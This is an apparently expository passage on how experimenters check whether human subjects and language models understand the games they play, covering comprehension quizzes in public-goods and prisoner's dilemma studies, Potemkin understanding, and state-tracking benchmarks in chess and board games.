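Cason and Plott proposed that many subjects thought they were in a first-price auction, in which a seller receives the price they named. Under that rule, selling at $2 gains you nothing, so you should ask for more and accept a smaller chance of selling. Suppose offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum *M*. If you ask for *s* dollars, you gain *s* − 2 dollars with probability (*M* − *s*)/*M*. Your average gain is largest when *s* is halfway between 2 and *M*, so you should ask for $4 if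 the maximum is $6 and $5 if it is $8. Under the real rules, the maximum makes no difference to the best price, but the subjects' prices did depend on it, which simple carelessness would not explain.

A *game form* is the set of rules that connects actions to outcomes, apart from how much anyone values those outcomes. Cason and Plott describe their subjects' mistake as a failure of *game form recognition*, in which the subjects wanted the money but misunderstood how to get it. In *The control of game form recognition in experiments* (2009), Chou, McConnell and colleagues had already studied such failures in a two-player guessing game.

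Even when people misread a task, the misreading may not explain everything they do in it. Cason and Plott suggested that such mistakes might explain the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more for something you own than you would pay to get it. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* tested this with a version of the procedure that identified which subjects understood it. Subjects who priced a known sum of money correctly and could calculate their payoffs still showed a robust endowment effect.

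### What control questions can miss

Experimenters usually give players a short quiz on the rules and payoffs before a game starts. Researchers now ask language models similar questions. People who pass may still not understand the game, and a dispute over two questions illustrates why.

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required players to answer every quiz question correctly before continuing. They then asked how much a player who wanted to maximize their own benefit should contribute if the rest of the group had contributed 30. Only 2.5% to 4% of players answered incorrectly. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that, in the study with the 4% error rate, 74% gave the wrong answer when asked whether the best contribution depends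 on what others contribute.

Both questions are about the same payoffs, but the first fixes the others' contributions at 30. A player could correctly answer zero and still believe that the answer would change if the others had given 60. Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players may think their own choice can influence what others do in the same round. Fixing the others' contributions also hides that mistake.

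*Conditional cooperation* (2016), a blog post by an economist who had studied the same behaviour, argues that the general question measures selfishness more than understanding, and that people who answer "yes" or "maybe" may understand the game better than those who answer "no". That would be reasonable in a repeated game where one player's generosity encourages others to be generous. But the question asks about the player's own earnings in one particular round, so "no" is the only correct answer.

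A player can also know the rules without seeing what follows from them. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, gave 72 students instructions and a quiz, then had them play games in which each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. With two players, the target is always below the midpoint of their numbers, so the lower number wins and zero can never lose. Only six students chose zero in both of the two-player games. Barak and Costa-Gomes also checked whether students could find the best reply to numbers they were shown, and whether their choices fitted their own predictions about other players. Twelve of the 72 passed both checks and chose zero at least once.

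A quiz can change the understanding it is meant to measure. Andreoni's questions came after the last round, and he suspected they had cleared up one student's confusion. Wang and colleagues used ten questions with feedback, which is closer to a lesson. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, object that the study had no comparison group with fewer questions, so nobody can tell how much the quiz reduced confusion. They also report that describing the game as taking from the fund instead of giving to it changed how many players misunderstood it.

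The decision form can also influence how much people contribute. In the experiment with 845 participants, some found every box already filled in with a contribution of 20 tokens, the maximum, and could change it for free. Only one of these 64 people gave nothing to the computers, compared with 19 out of 64 when the boxes contained zeros.

### Whether the estimates of confusion are too high

Several economists think that experiments with computers exaggerate confusion. The blog post argues that players may have understood the payoffs but missed the unusual line about computers in the instructions. This is a fair objection to the 2016 experiment, but it is weaker against the 2022 one. In that experiment, participants played with both people and computers, and had to click a button reading "I understand that I am in a group with the computer only," yet 83% still contributed something when playing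 with computers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people follow social norms even with computers. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* (2023) offers some support. People in its prisoner's dilemma treated a computer much like a human, but defected 16% more often against a roulette wheel. If a computer still feels like a partner, replacing people with computers does not fully remove the social motive. However, the players did not know how the computer made its choices, and may reasonably have thought it would respond to theirs.

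Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tested the confusion hypothesis another way in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, by telling some players which strategies maximized their own income and the group's. This information had no statistically significant effect on contributions, which is the best evidence here that not knowing the profitable strategy explains only a small part of why people contribute.

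Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin reply that instinct and disbelief would also affect games with people. A cooperative habit strong enough to make players give when paired with a random number generator may also make them give to anonymous strangers, whatever they think of those strangers. This reply seems right, although it supports a narrower claim than the word "confusion" suggests. The computer condition measures giving that does not depend on anyone benefiting, which includes giving from habits and norms as well as from misread payoffs, and a researcher who wants to infer kindness from contributions has to subtract all such giving.

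### Testing a motive and a misreading

Two parts of these designs can also be used with other players, including language models. One is a condition in which the supposed motive gives the player no reason to act. In the earlier example, a model looks generous in the prisoner's dilemma because it has swapped the 5 and the 0 in the payoff table. If its partner is a program that moves at random and nobody collects the program's points, a generous player who understands this has no reason to cooperate. The model that swapped the payoffs will keep cooperating, but so will a model that cooperates out of habit.

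To distinguish confusion from choice, the experimenter needs to identify a specific misreading that would lead to different behaviour. Cason and Plott could test theirs because it implied that prices would follow a number that should not have mattered. Bull, Courty and colleagues, in *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects*, propose tests that compare behaviour in the pricing task with behaviour in the game that people supposedly mistake it for. To test whether a model swaps the 5 and the 0 when it reads the payoff table, the experimenter can exchange them in the real table. Cooperating then earns more whatever the partner does, so a self-interested player who reads the table correctly will cooperate, as will a habitual cooperator. A model that still swaps the cells will defect and lose points.

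## Asking the model about the rules and the history

Asking a language model about a payoff table is the quickest way to find out whether it has swapped the 5 and the 0. Nearly every move in the prisoner's dilemma is plausible, but "How many points does A get if A defects and B cooperates?" has only one right answer. A *comprehension question* like this one has a checkable answer about the rules, the history or the current state, and the experimenter asks it separately from the model's move.

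Fontana and colleagues devised such questions for the prisoner's dilemma. They kept the description of the game and the record of play, but replaced the prompt's final request for a move with a question. The questions are of three types. The examples below use the sample prompt in their appendix, in which the game has reached round 7.

| Family | Example question | Where the answer is in the prompt |
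|---|---|---|
| Rules | What is the lowest payoff A can get in a single round? | The smallest number in the list of payoffs |
| Rules | Which actions is A allowed to play? | The list of actions |
| Rules | What does A get if A defects and B cooperates? | A sentence giving that payoff |
| Time | What is the current round? | A line giving the round number |
| Time | Which action did A play in round 5? | The entry for round 5 |
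| Time | How many points did A collect in round 5? | The entry for round 5 |
| State | How many times did A choose Cooperate? | A line of totals |
| State | What is A's total payoff? | A line of totals |

The researchers ran three games of 100 rounds against an opponent that chose at random. At every round they asked the questions about both players and every earlier round, which came to 198 questions about past actions at round 100. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered most kinds of question with an accuracy between 0.8 and 1.0.

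Fontana and colleagues kept rewriting the prompt until Llama 2 answered well. They did not adjust it for the other two models, which scored very highly with the final version. Telling Llama 2 to think step by step did not improve its answers.

### Writing the totals into the prompt

An early version of the prompt listed each round but gave no totals. Llama 2 was bad at adding up A's points from this history and at counting how often a player had chosen each action. Fontana and colleagues then had the software calculate these totals and add them to the prompt, and accuracy on these questions became nearly perfect.

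Supplying the totals was a reasonable fix for a study of cooperation, since human players often have a scoreboard and a model's apparent generosity shouldn't depend on its arithmetic. But it also turned the question into a request to copy a number, so Llama 2 went from poor to nearly perfect without learning to add or count. The improvement is therefore no evidence that the model can keep score, and the weakness would presumably return in any experiment that left the totals out.

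The sample prompt also shows how a model can answer correctly about the prompt and still be wrong about the game. The prompt lists rounds 2 to 6 and gives A a total of 7 points, which is correct for those five rounds but omits whatever A earned in round 1. A model that answers 7 may therefore have the wrong score for the whole game.

When the text includes the totals, a script could pass almost the whole test by searching for "Round 5" or "In total" and printing the word or number that follows. Only the questions about the lowest and highest payoffs would also require it to compare the numbers in the list. The script would need no information about the prisoner's dilemma and could not choose a move.

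These questions are useful for finding misreadings, because a model that fails them clearly has a problem. Passing them is weaker evidence of comprehension as defined here, because they test only part of it: rule recall and the ability to find things in a record. None of them asks what would happen if a payoff changed, or which action earns more against an opponent who always defects.

A score of 0.95 is also worse than it sounds when a decision depends on several facts at once. If a model reports each past move correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will report all of its opponent's last ten moves correctly only about 60% of the time.

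### How much history to include

Fontana and colleagues also tested whether the models used the history when playing. They chose an opponent that always defects because defecting is the only sensible reply once a player recognizes this.

Llama 2 soon began to defect, but after round 50 it cooperated every time unless the history was cut to the last ten rounds. The researchers tried a range of history lengths, measuring cooperation over the last ten rounds of each game, and found that lengths of around ten gave the expected result. They suggest that Llama 2 drifted toward cooperation both because it generally tends to choose positive-sounding options and because it has difficulty extracting useful information from long prompts. The experiment does not show how much each contributed.

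The other two models behaved differently. Llama 3 kept defecting even with the full history. GPT-3.5 moved towards defection much more slowly and settled at cooperating in about 20% of rounds, whatever the length of the history. GPT-3.5 had answered the comprehension questions very accurately, so misreading the payoffs or the history is an unlikely reason for its continued cooperation. Some of the cooperation may be noise, since the researchers used a setting that makes a model's replies vary from one run to the next. Some may also have been a test of whether the opponent had changed its behaviour, though 20% of rounds is a lot for that purpose when the opponent never cooperated.

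Fontana and colleagues used a ten-round history in the rest of the study because Llama 2, when given one, played as a player who understood the situation would. That makes for a better experiment on cooperation, but it means that Llama 2's steady defection under this setting isn't independent evidence that it understood. The shorter history also removes information that a player might want. In round 40, a player that sees only the last ten rounds cannot tell whether its partner betrayed it in round 3.

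### The same questions in the naming game

Ashery and colleagues adapted the questions to the naming game. They took eight players from one simulation (five for Llama 3), replayed each player's interactions with the five-round memory it had at the time, and asked every question that applied. This gave about 100 test interactions for each model. Accuracy was nearly always above 0.8 and usually close to 1.

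The exception was Llama-2-70b-Chat, which scored below 0.8 when counting how often it had played a given letter. It often mixed up the two players or counted both players' choices. Suppose Player 1 has played F, F, J, F, J and Player 2 has played J, F, J, J, F. Asked how often Player 1 chose F, a model should answer 3, but it will answer 2 if it confuses the players and 5 if it counts both. Such wrong answers are more informative than a low average because they point to a particular misreading that an experimenter can look for in the moves. That misreading would be serious in the naming game, where the whole problem is to predict the partner's letter.

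In the supplement that reports these scores, Ashery and colleagues also say, as mentioned earlier, that players sometimes accepted a loss in order to hurt their partner. All the models scored at least 0.8 on the questions about payoffs. When asked about each player separately, a model can correctly say that Player 1 and Player 2 each lose 50 points after a mismatch, without combining the two answers and seeing that it cannot get ahead by causing a mismatch. Ashery and colleagues don't say how often players made these spiteful moves or which models did so, so the answers and the moves may not have come from the same model.

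*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, September 2026) used the same questions to screen four models before a larger study of the naming game. It tested each model on 100 randomly generated players.

| Question | Phi-4 | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest payoff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Allowed actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
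| Payoff for a given pair of actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Current round | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Action in a past round | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Points in a past round | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Number of times a player chose an action | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Total payoff | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The Llama column shows why a single question about the rules is not enough. The model always gave the lowest and highest payoffs correctly, but when asked for the payoff from a particular pair of actions, it was wrong 18% of the time. The naming game has only two payoffs, so the model knew both numbers but sometimes matched them to the wrong outcomes. An experimenter who had asked only for the lowest and highest payoffs would have concluded that the model knew the payoffs perfectly.

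Counting was the hardest task for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B gave every total payoff correctly but miscounted past actions about a quarter of the time. This would make sense if the software supplied the score and left the counting to the model, as it did in the experiment by Ashery and colleagues. The four models are small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so their mistakes are a poor guide to what the largest current models can do. But small models are cheap to run, so researchers often use them for simulations with many players, and weak counting can still affect published results.

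### Why an exam that works for people may not work for a model

A teacher who asks a pupil to define a term assumes that the answer shows whether the pupil can apply it. Someone who can define a haiku as a three-line poem of five, seven and five syllables can usually recognize one, and someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that such tests work on people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. If language models misunderstand them in other ways, a model can pass the test without understanding the concept.

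Their formal version starts with all the statements and examples that bear on a concept. An *interpretation* is a function *f* that marks each of them as valid or invalid, and the correct interpretation is *f*\*. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions for which, of all the interpretations a human might hold, only *f*\* gives entirely correct answers. A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation. A model has *potemkin understanding*, named after the fake villages of the story, if it answers the whole keystone correctly but its interpretation differs from *f*\* elsewhere.

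An invented example from game theory shows how this can happen. Suppose that people who misunderstand strict dominance (earning more whatever the other player does) always do so in one of two ways: they forget that ties are ruled out, or they look for the action with the highest payoff in the table. The examiner can use the prisoner's dilemma and two small games:

- In game 1, Up earns 3 against Left and 2 against Right, while Down earns 3 and 1.
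- In game 2, Up earns 5 against Left and 0 against Right, while Down earns 1 and 1.

| What the player takes "strictly dominant" to mean | Prisoner's dilemma: is Defect dominant? | Game 1: is Up dominant? | Game 2: is Up dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always earns more (correct) | Yes | No | No |
| Never earns less, and sometimes earns more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the only action that can earn the highest payoff | Yes | No | Yes |
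| Is called "Defect" | Yes | No | No |

The prisoner's dilemma is useless as an exam question here because everyone gets it right. Games 1 and 2 together form a keystone for people, since each catches one of the two human mistakes. But a model might have learned from thousands of textbook examples that the dominant action is the one called Defect. No human student would make this mistake, so no examiner would think to test for it, and the model would get full marks. Swapping the names of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma would reveal the mistake.

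Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid for models if models and people can misunderstand a concept in the same ways. Strictly, the exams would be valid as long as models had no misunderstandings that people lack. Exam answers raise the same problem as behaviour over the rounds of a game, since many different rules can fit them.

### Defining a concept and using it

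To see how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts. Nine came from game theory: strict dominance, weak dominance, iterated dominance, pure and mixed Nash equilibrium, Pareto optimality, best response, zero-sum games and symmetric games. The others were literary techniques and psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

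The researchers then tested whether a model that had defined a concept correctly could use it. For classification, they recruited economics doctoral students to write five true and five false examples of each game-theory concept, and asked the models which were which. For generation, a model had to construct a game with specified features, such as a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which no player can gain without another losing). For editing, a model had to change a game so that the game became an example of the concept or stopped being one. Programs checked the constructed and edited games.

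The error rates for the nine game-theory concepts, after a correct definition, were as follows.

| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 24% | 56% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 22% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 78% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18% | 100% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 78% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9% | 63% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL | 27% | 100% | 51% |

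Mancoridis and colleagues double the classification error rates they publish, so that 1 stands for guessing, which gets half of the answers wrong. The published classification rate over all three fields is 0.55, so the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. They did not double the rates for generation and editing, which are both 40% over all fields.

The high failure rates for generating game theory examples are the least reliable figures, because each model constructed only one game per concept. GPT-4o's 78% is seven failures out of nine. A model could also get the concept right but fail by breaking a side condition. Some prompts required every number in the payoff table to be different, so a model that built a correct Nash equilibrium but used the number 4 twice would have failed. For symmetric games, the prompt required all the numbers to be different across both players' payoffs.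 Taken literally, this is impossible, because in a symmetric game both players get the same payoff when they choose the same action. But that impossible condition can explain at most one failure per model. The classification task is better evidence because it had no such conditions, and models still got about a fifth of the yes-or-no questions wrong just after giving the correct definition.

Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models gave consistent answers. They had each model produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether each was an example. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted its earlier answers 52% of the time, no better than chance, and GPT-4o did so 44% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, did so 1% of the time. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of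 dominance would not contradict itself, so the two high rates suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o lacked even a consistent wrong definition. The low rate for o3-mini suggests that the problem was already shrinking in early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

### Objections to the Potemkin study

*Potemkin Understanding* assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, calls this obviously wrong because students memorize definitions to pass exams all the time. The public-goods experiments support this objection. In one of them, most players who could name the best contribution in a particular case were wrong about whether it depended on the other players.

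Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that the easy question was never a keystone, because people with the wrong interpretation can answer it. Their formal argument would still hold, since it is true by definition, but keystones would be harder to find, and the argument does not show that any given set of questions is one. The researchers also considered whether a definition alone was too easy a test, so they required models to classify several examples correctly as well. With this stricter requirement, later performance was only modestly better.

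Another criticism in the post is that the study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they believe no person who understood the concept would make, but a selection of examples cannot replace a human error rate. Without that rate, nobody can say whether the gap between defining a concept and using it is peculiar to models. The comparison is not needed, though, to test whether a model's correct definition guarantees correct use. If a model defines weak dominance perfectly but misclassifies one example in five, the definition does not guarantee correct use, whether or not students make the same mistakes.

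The post also criticizes the doubled error rates, suggesting that they may make the results look worse. This criticism of the presentation is fair, but the post's own table halves all the error rates, including those for generation and editing, which were never doubled. Its overall figure for those tasks is 20% but should be 40%.

The post doesn't discuss one limit on the study's relevance to play. A model learns the definition of a Nash equilibrium in training but reads a particular game's payoffs in its prompt, so failing to apply the definition differs from failing to apply a payoff table a few lines above the question. In both cases, though, a model can produce the right words by retrieving them, which doesn't show that it can work out what follows from them.

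### Questions asked just before the move

Fontana and colleagues ask their comprehension questions instead of requesting a move. A correct answer shows that the model can find the information when asked, but it may not look for the same information when it chooses a move in another call. In *GAMEBoT*, Lin, Roberts and colleagues (2025) have the model answer questions and choose a move in the same reply. Their starting point was that a model may win by luck, picking the right action after nonsensical reasoning.

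*GAMEBoT* is a benchmark with eight games: Othello, Pong, Surround, checkers, noughts and crosses, Connect 4, Texas hold'em poker and a negotiation game. For each one, Lin and colleagues identified two or three smaller problems that a player should solve before moving. The model must write down its answers to these problems before choosing its action. At every turn, a program works out the correct answers from the position and marks the model's answers.

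In Surround, each player steers a line that grows as it moves, and a player who runs into a wall or a line loses. The model must report what is in the four neighbouring squares, list the possible moves, and say whether each leads to a safe path of at least ten empty squares. Suppose there is a wall above the player and its own line below, with a dead end four squares long to the left and open space to the right. A model that reports the squares correctly and lists left and right as possible moves has read the position correctly. If it then says that left is safe, its error is in planning ahead. If it wrongly reports an empty square above, it has misread the board, and its later answers may follow logically from that mistake. If it says that left is safe but moves right anyway, it survives, and the error appears only when its answers are marked. Keeping track of the board over a whole game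 is a separate difficulty.

Lin and colleagues tested 17 models, with each pair playing 20 matches of each game. GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, scored only 0.52 out of 1 on the intermediate problems. Across the models, these scores strongly predicted the match results. We would expect this if solving the problems helps a model to win, but models that are better in general would probably do well at both even if they ignored their written answers when choosing a move.

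Asking the questions during play also changes the play. The prompts contain the full rules and strategies from guides by expert players, and Lin and colleagues report that working through the smaller problems makes models play better. As with the ten-question quiz in the public-goods game, a model may learn from the test some of what the test is supposed to measure. A model that checks for dead ends because of an instruction in its prompt may not check for them without it. To find out, an experimenter would have to run the same positions without the questions and compare the moves.

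## Keeping track of the game as play goes on

A chess player needs to know how the pieces move and keep track of where they are. The rules stay the same throughout a game, but the position changes with every move, so a player can remember every rule and still lose track of the position.

In most experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, the software keeps track of the game by writing the history into the prompt. An ordinary chess program stores the board and checks every move against it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that a language model playing from text is not guaranteed to have an accurate record of the board. An experimenter has to test whether it tracks the pieces correctly.

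### How small errors add up

Suppose a model has a 99% chance of correctly updating its representation of the position after each move, its errors are independent, and it never corrects one. The probability that the representation is still right after *n* moves is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 0.37 after 100 moves.

| Accuracy of each update | Still right after 10 moves | After 50 moves | After 100 moves |
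|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A model that updates the position correctly on 95% of moves would seem reliable in a short test, but by move 14 it would more likely than not have the wrong position.

The calculation holds only if errors persist. If the software supplies the correct position before every move, an earlier mistake can't carry over, and the model has a 99% chance of being right at move 100. It still has only a 37% chance of making no mistakes in all 100 moves, which matters if one illegal move loses the game. Some errors also cancel themselves. For example, a model that forgets a lamp is on will be right again if somebody switches the lamp off.

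### A move that is legal on the wrong board

Chess players name squares by a letter for the column and a number for the row. A game can begin like this:

1. White moves a pawn to e4, and Black moves a pawn to e5.
2. White moves a knight to f3, and Black moves a knight to c6.
3. White moves a bishop to b5, and Black moves a pawn from d7 to d6.
4. White castles, and it is Black's turn.

White's bishop on b5, Black's knight on c6 and Black's king on e8 now stand on one diagonal. The only other square between the bishop and the king, d7, is empty. Moving the knight would expose the king to attack by the bishop, so the rules forbid the knight to move.

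Suppose Black misses the pawn's move and thinks the pawn is still on d7. There, the pawn would shield the king, and the knight could legally go to d4. The move also looks familiar, because knight to d4 is a known reply one turn earlier, when the pawn really is on d7. Black plays it, and the software rejects it as illegal.

If Black had moved the other knight to f6, the software would have accepted the move and nobody would have noticed the mistake, because the move is legal on both boards. A player can therefore make only legal moves and still be wrong about the position. An illegal move is also ambiguous, because Black could know where the pawn is but overlook the bishop.

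| Explanation | What happens in the example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread input | The prompt shows the pawn on d6, but the model reads d7 | Ask the model to name the piece on each square of a supplied position |
| Lost state | The model sees only the list of moves and fails to update the pawn | Supply the current position and see whether the error disappears |
| Failure to compute legality | The model knows where every piece is but misses that the knight cannot move | Supply the position, check that the model reads it correctly, and ask for the legal moves |
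| Weak planning | The model knows its legal moves and chooses a bad one | Supply the legal moves and score the choice |

A legal-move rate can also include failures that may be problems of format. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts an answer as illegal if the software cannot extract a move from it or if the notation fits more than one move.

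### Tracking a few objects through a series of changes

Chess involves much more than tracking, so it helps to start with simpler tasks. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave models three tasks that a person can do with pencil and paper. In one, three people stand in a line and change places. In another, they swap what they are holding. In the third, switches turn lights on or off in three rooms. Each test consisted of a starting state, up to ten changes, and a question about the final state. Each task had 50 sequences.

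In an example of the swapping task, A holds an apple, B a banana and C nothing. C swaps with B and gets the banana. A then swaps with C and gets it, and C swaps with A and gets it back. A player who ignored the swaps would answer that C holds nothing.

Rezaee and colleagues included questions with no changes to check that the models understood the task. Nearly all models answered these almost perfectly. The main exception was the small Llama 3 8B, which got only 46% of them right in the line-up task, so its mistakes on that task's other questions are poor evidence of how well it tracks changes. The researchers also scored an imaginary player who always answers from the starting state, like the one who says C holds nothing.

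These are the results for the swapping task, in which a guess is right a third of the time:

| Player | No swaps | 1 swap | 2 swaps | 3 swaps | 5 swaps | 10 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 62% | 45% | 25% | 31% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 58% | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B, told to write out its reasoning | 100% | 100% | 72% | 86% | 82% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
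| Answers from the starting state | 100% | 35% | 40% | 37% | 40% | 34% |

Llama 3 70B handled one swap perfectly, so it understood what a swap was. After three swaps, it did no better than a player who ignored them all. Small independent errors would not cause such a sudden drop. It looks more like a limit on how many steps the model could carry out in sequence without writing anything down, which is the explanation Rezaee and colleagues offer. The large improvement from written reasoning supports this, because the model could then read each intermediate state from its own text.

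GPT-4o seems not to have needed the instruction, but it wrote out its reasoning anyway. Its replies grew longer with more swaps, almost as much without the instruction as with it. Its near-perfect scores are therefore not evidence that it could track the swaps without writing out its reasoning.

A player can answer some questions without tracking the whole state. In the lights task, each switch sets a light to on or off, so a player need only find the last press that affected the room. Without written reasoning, Llama 3 70B did better on this task, scoring 88% after five presses, though guessing is also easier with two possible answers. In the line-up task, adding two more people did not lower the scores. Rezaee and colleagues suggest that this made a question more likely to be about two people whose relative positions had not changed. They also found that models did better when people moved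 a set number of steps than when people swapped places. Movements of 5, 3 and −2 add up to 6 in any order, but changing the order of swaps can change the result.

### Calculating the next position from written rules

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* extends this kind of test to 35 games, with the complete rules of each in the prompt as logical statements. A program computed the correct answers. An answer counted as exact only if it contained every fact it should and no others. The strongest of the four models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, achieved these rates:

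| Task | All 35 games | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 95.6% | 85% |
| List every legal action in a given position | 83.9% | 15% |
| Give the position after five given moves | 73.4% | 65% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting position | 65.3% | 10% |

In chess, the model was far better at saying where the pieces would be after five moves than at listing the legal moves in a position it could see. Tracking a position and working out which moves are legal in it are evidently different abilities. The 15% score for listing legal moves is harsh, though, because a chess position often has about thirty of them and a single omission makes the answer wrong. The model's lists mostly overlapped with the correct ones, and a player who misses two of thirty legal moves can still always choose a legal one.

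The model got one move right 95.6% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get five moves right about 80% of the time, since 0.956 to the fifth power is 0.80, but it managed only 73.4%. The five-move task also required it to derive the starting position from the rules, which added another chance for error. Part of the shortfall came from punctuation. In a game called battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was exactly right after five moves only 30% of the time, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time. The paper attributes this to complex interactions in the game, but also reports that Pro had the facts right and repeatedly put brackets in the wrong place. The misplaced brackets fit the results better, because Pro's failed answers earned no partial credit, as happens when the software cannot read an answer.

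Another mistake came from an assumption about the rules, not from a failure of memory. The written rules of a farming game omitted two lines, so a player who bought one kind of goods lost any other kind. The models assumed that the player kept everything, as a real farmer would. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed the omission when the researchers asked whether the rules contained mistakes. While playing, it had in effect been tracking the state of the game the designer probably meant to write, rather than the game the rules described.

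### When the position is a picture

People usually learn a board game by looking at the table with the rulebook in hand. In *LLMs as Rules Oracles*, Peper, Gandra and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in this situation with a benchmark called LudoBench. It contains 638 questions about images of five tabletop games, from the simple tile-laying game Kingdomino to Pax Renaissance, which has a 44-page rulebook. The questions have three levels of difficulty. For Kingdomino, a model might have to count the crowns in the picture (perception), work out how many points the player has (rules), or choose the new tile that would add the most points (a puzzle).

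| Type of question | Average of nine models | Hobbyist players |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | about 63% | 96.7% |
| Applying the rules | about 36% | 89.1% |
| Short optimization puzzles | about 8% | 82.2% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because their averages include runs without a rulebook, which the hobbyists always had. But the models still scored lower than the hobbyists when given the rules. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model, was the only one to exceed 20% on the puzzles for any game, with or without a rulebook. The newest models in the study date from late 2025.

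Since the rules questions also require reading the picture, part of the drop from 63% to 36% may be misreading carried over from the easier level. Four of the mistakes that Peper and colleagues describe show how different the causes can be:

- Asked to count the blue concessions on a map, a model correctly explained that they are blue pawns on the borders, then counted four when there were two. It had misread the picture.
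- In Kingdomino, a model read the board correctly but counted only the three grassland squares next to the crowns instead of all five connected ones. It gave a score of 11 instead of 17 because it had misapplied a rule.
- A model planned to lay two tiles, forgot the first while placing the second, and proposed an impossible position. It had lost the state within its own plan.
- A model chose two good placements worth 25 points and overlooked a pair worth 28, which is ordinary weak planning.

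Peper and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o had found the relevant rule in 30 questions about Pax Renaissance. Without a rulebook, it produced the right rule in six cases and answered one of those correctly. With the text of the rulebook, it found the rule in 22 cases and answered 14 of those correctly. With images of the pages, it found the rule in 27 and answered 15 of those correctly. A better rulebook helped the model much more with recalling the rule than with applying it to the scene. Thirty questions and one old model are too little to establish a general rate, but they do show that the model could recall the right rule and still answer incorrectly.

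The format in which a model receives the position can matter a lot. *Knowing Is Not Seeing: Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs*, from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, compares models and people on 28 levels of a physics puzzle game. The best model without a text description of the game state solved nine levels. With a description, Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 (82%), while people passed an average of 61%. A low score from images alone would have understated what the model could work out.

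Studies disagree about how well models perceive game scenes. *VS-Bench* (2025) tested models on 400 labelled samples from each of its games and found that they could recognize positions, orientations and game status well enough to play. Much of the difference from LudoBench may arise because VS-Bench's questions cover basic elements of each scene, while LudoBench's scenes are often cluttered with cards and tokens.

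*Seeing Without Understanding*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses controlled tests on board games to separate perception, rule reasoning and simulation. When models misread a board, they tended to shift neighbouring pieces in the same direction. Even when they read the board perfectly, they failed to apply the rules correctly. They were better at checking whether a completed move had been legal than at predicting whether a future move was possible. These problems persisted with stronger versions of the models and with step-by-step instructions.

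Models can still lose track of the game's state when they are given text instead of images. *Denser Input, Worse Agent* reports that models working from images had additional trouble with which way objects were facing, but that their beliefs about a scene drifted from turn to turn at about the same rate as those of text-only models.

A model that reads the screen well may not play well. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (November 2026) ranked 13 models on reading the screen and on strategy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.34, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few models. One model came last at reading the screen but sixth at strategy.

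### Chess with the board supplied

Several chess experiments vary how much the software does to keep track of the game. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from February 2026 play one another, with 40 games for each pair. Before every move, a model received the full list of past moves and the current position in a compact notation called FEN, but not a list of legal moves. After an illegal or unreadable answer, it had three more attempts, without being told what was wrong, and lost the game if they all failed.

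The best models rarely needed retries. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash needed fewer than 0.2 per game, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five, and often more than ten. A frequent mistake was a move that left the player's own king in check.

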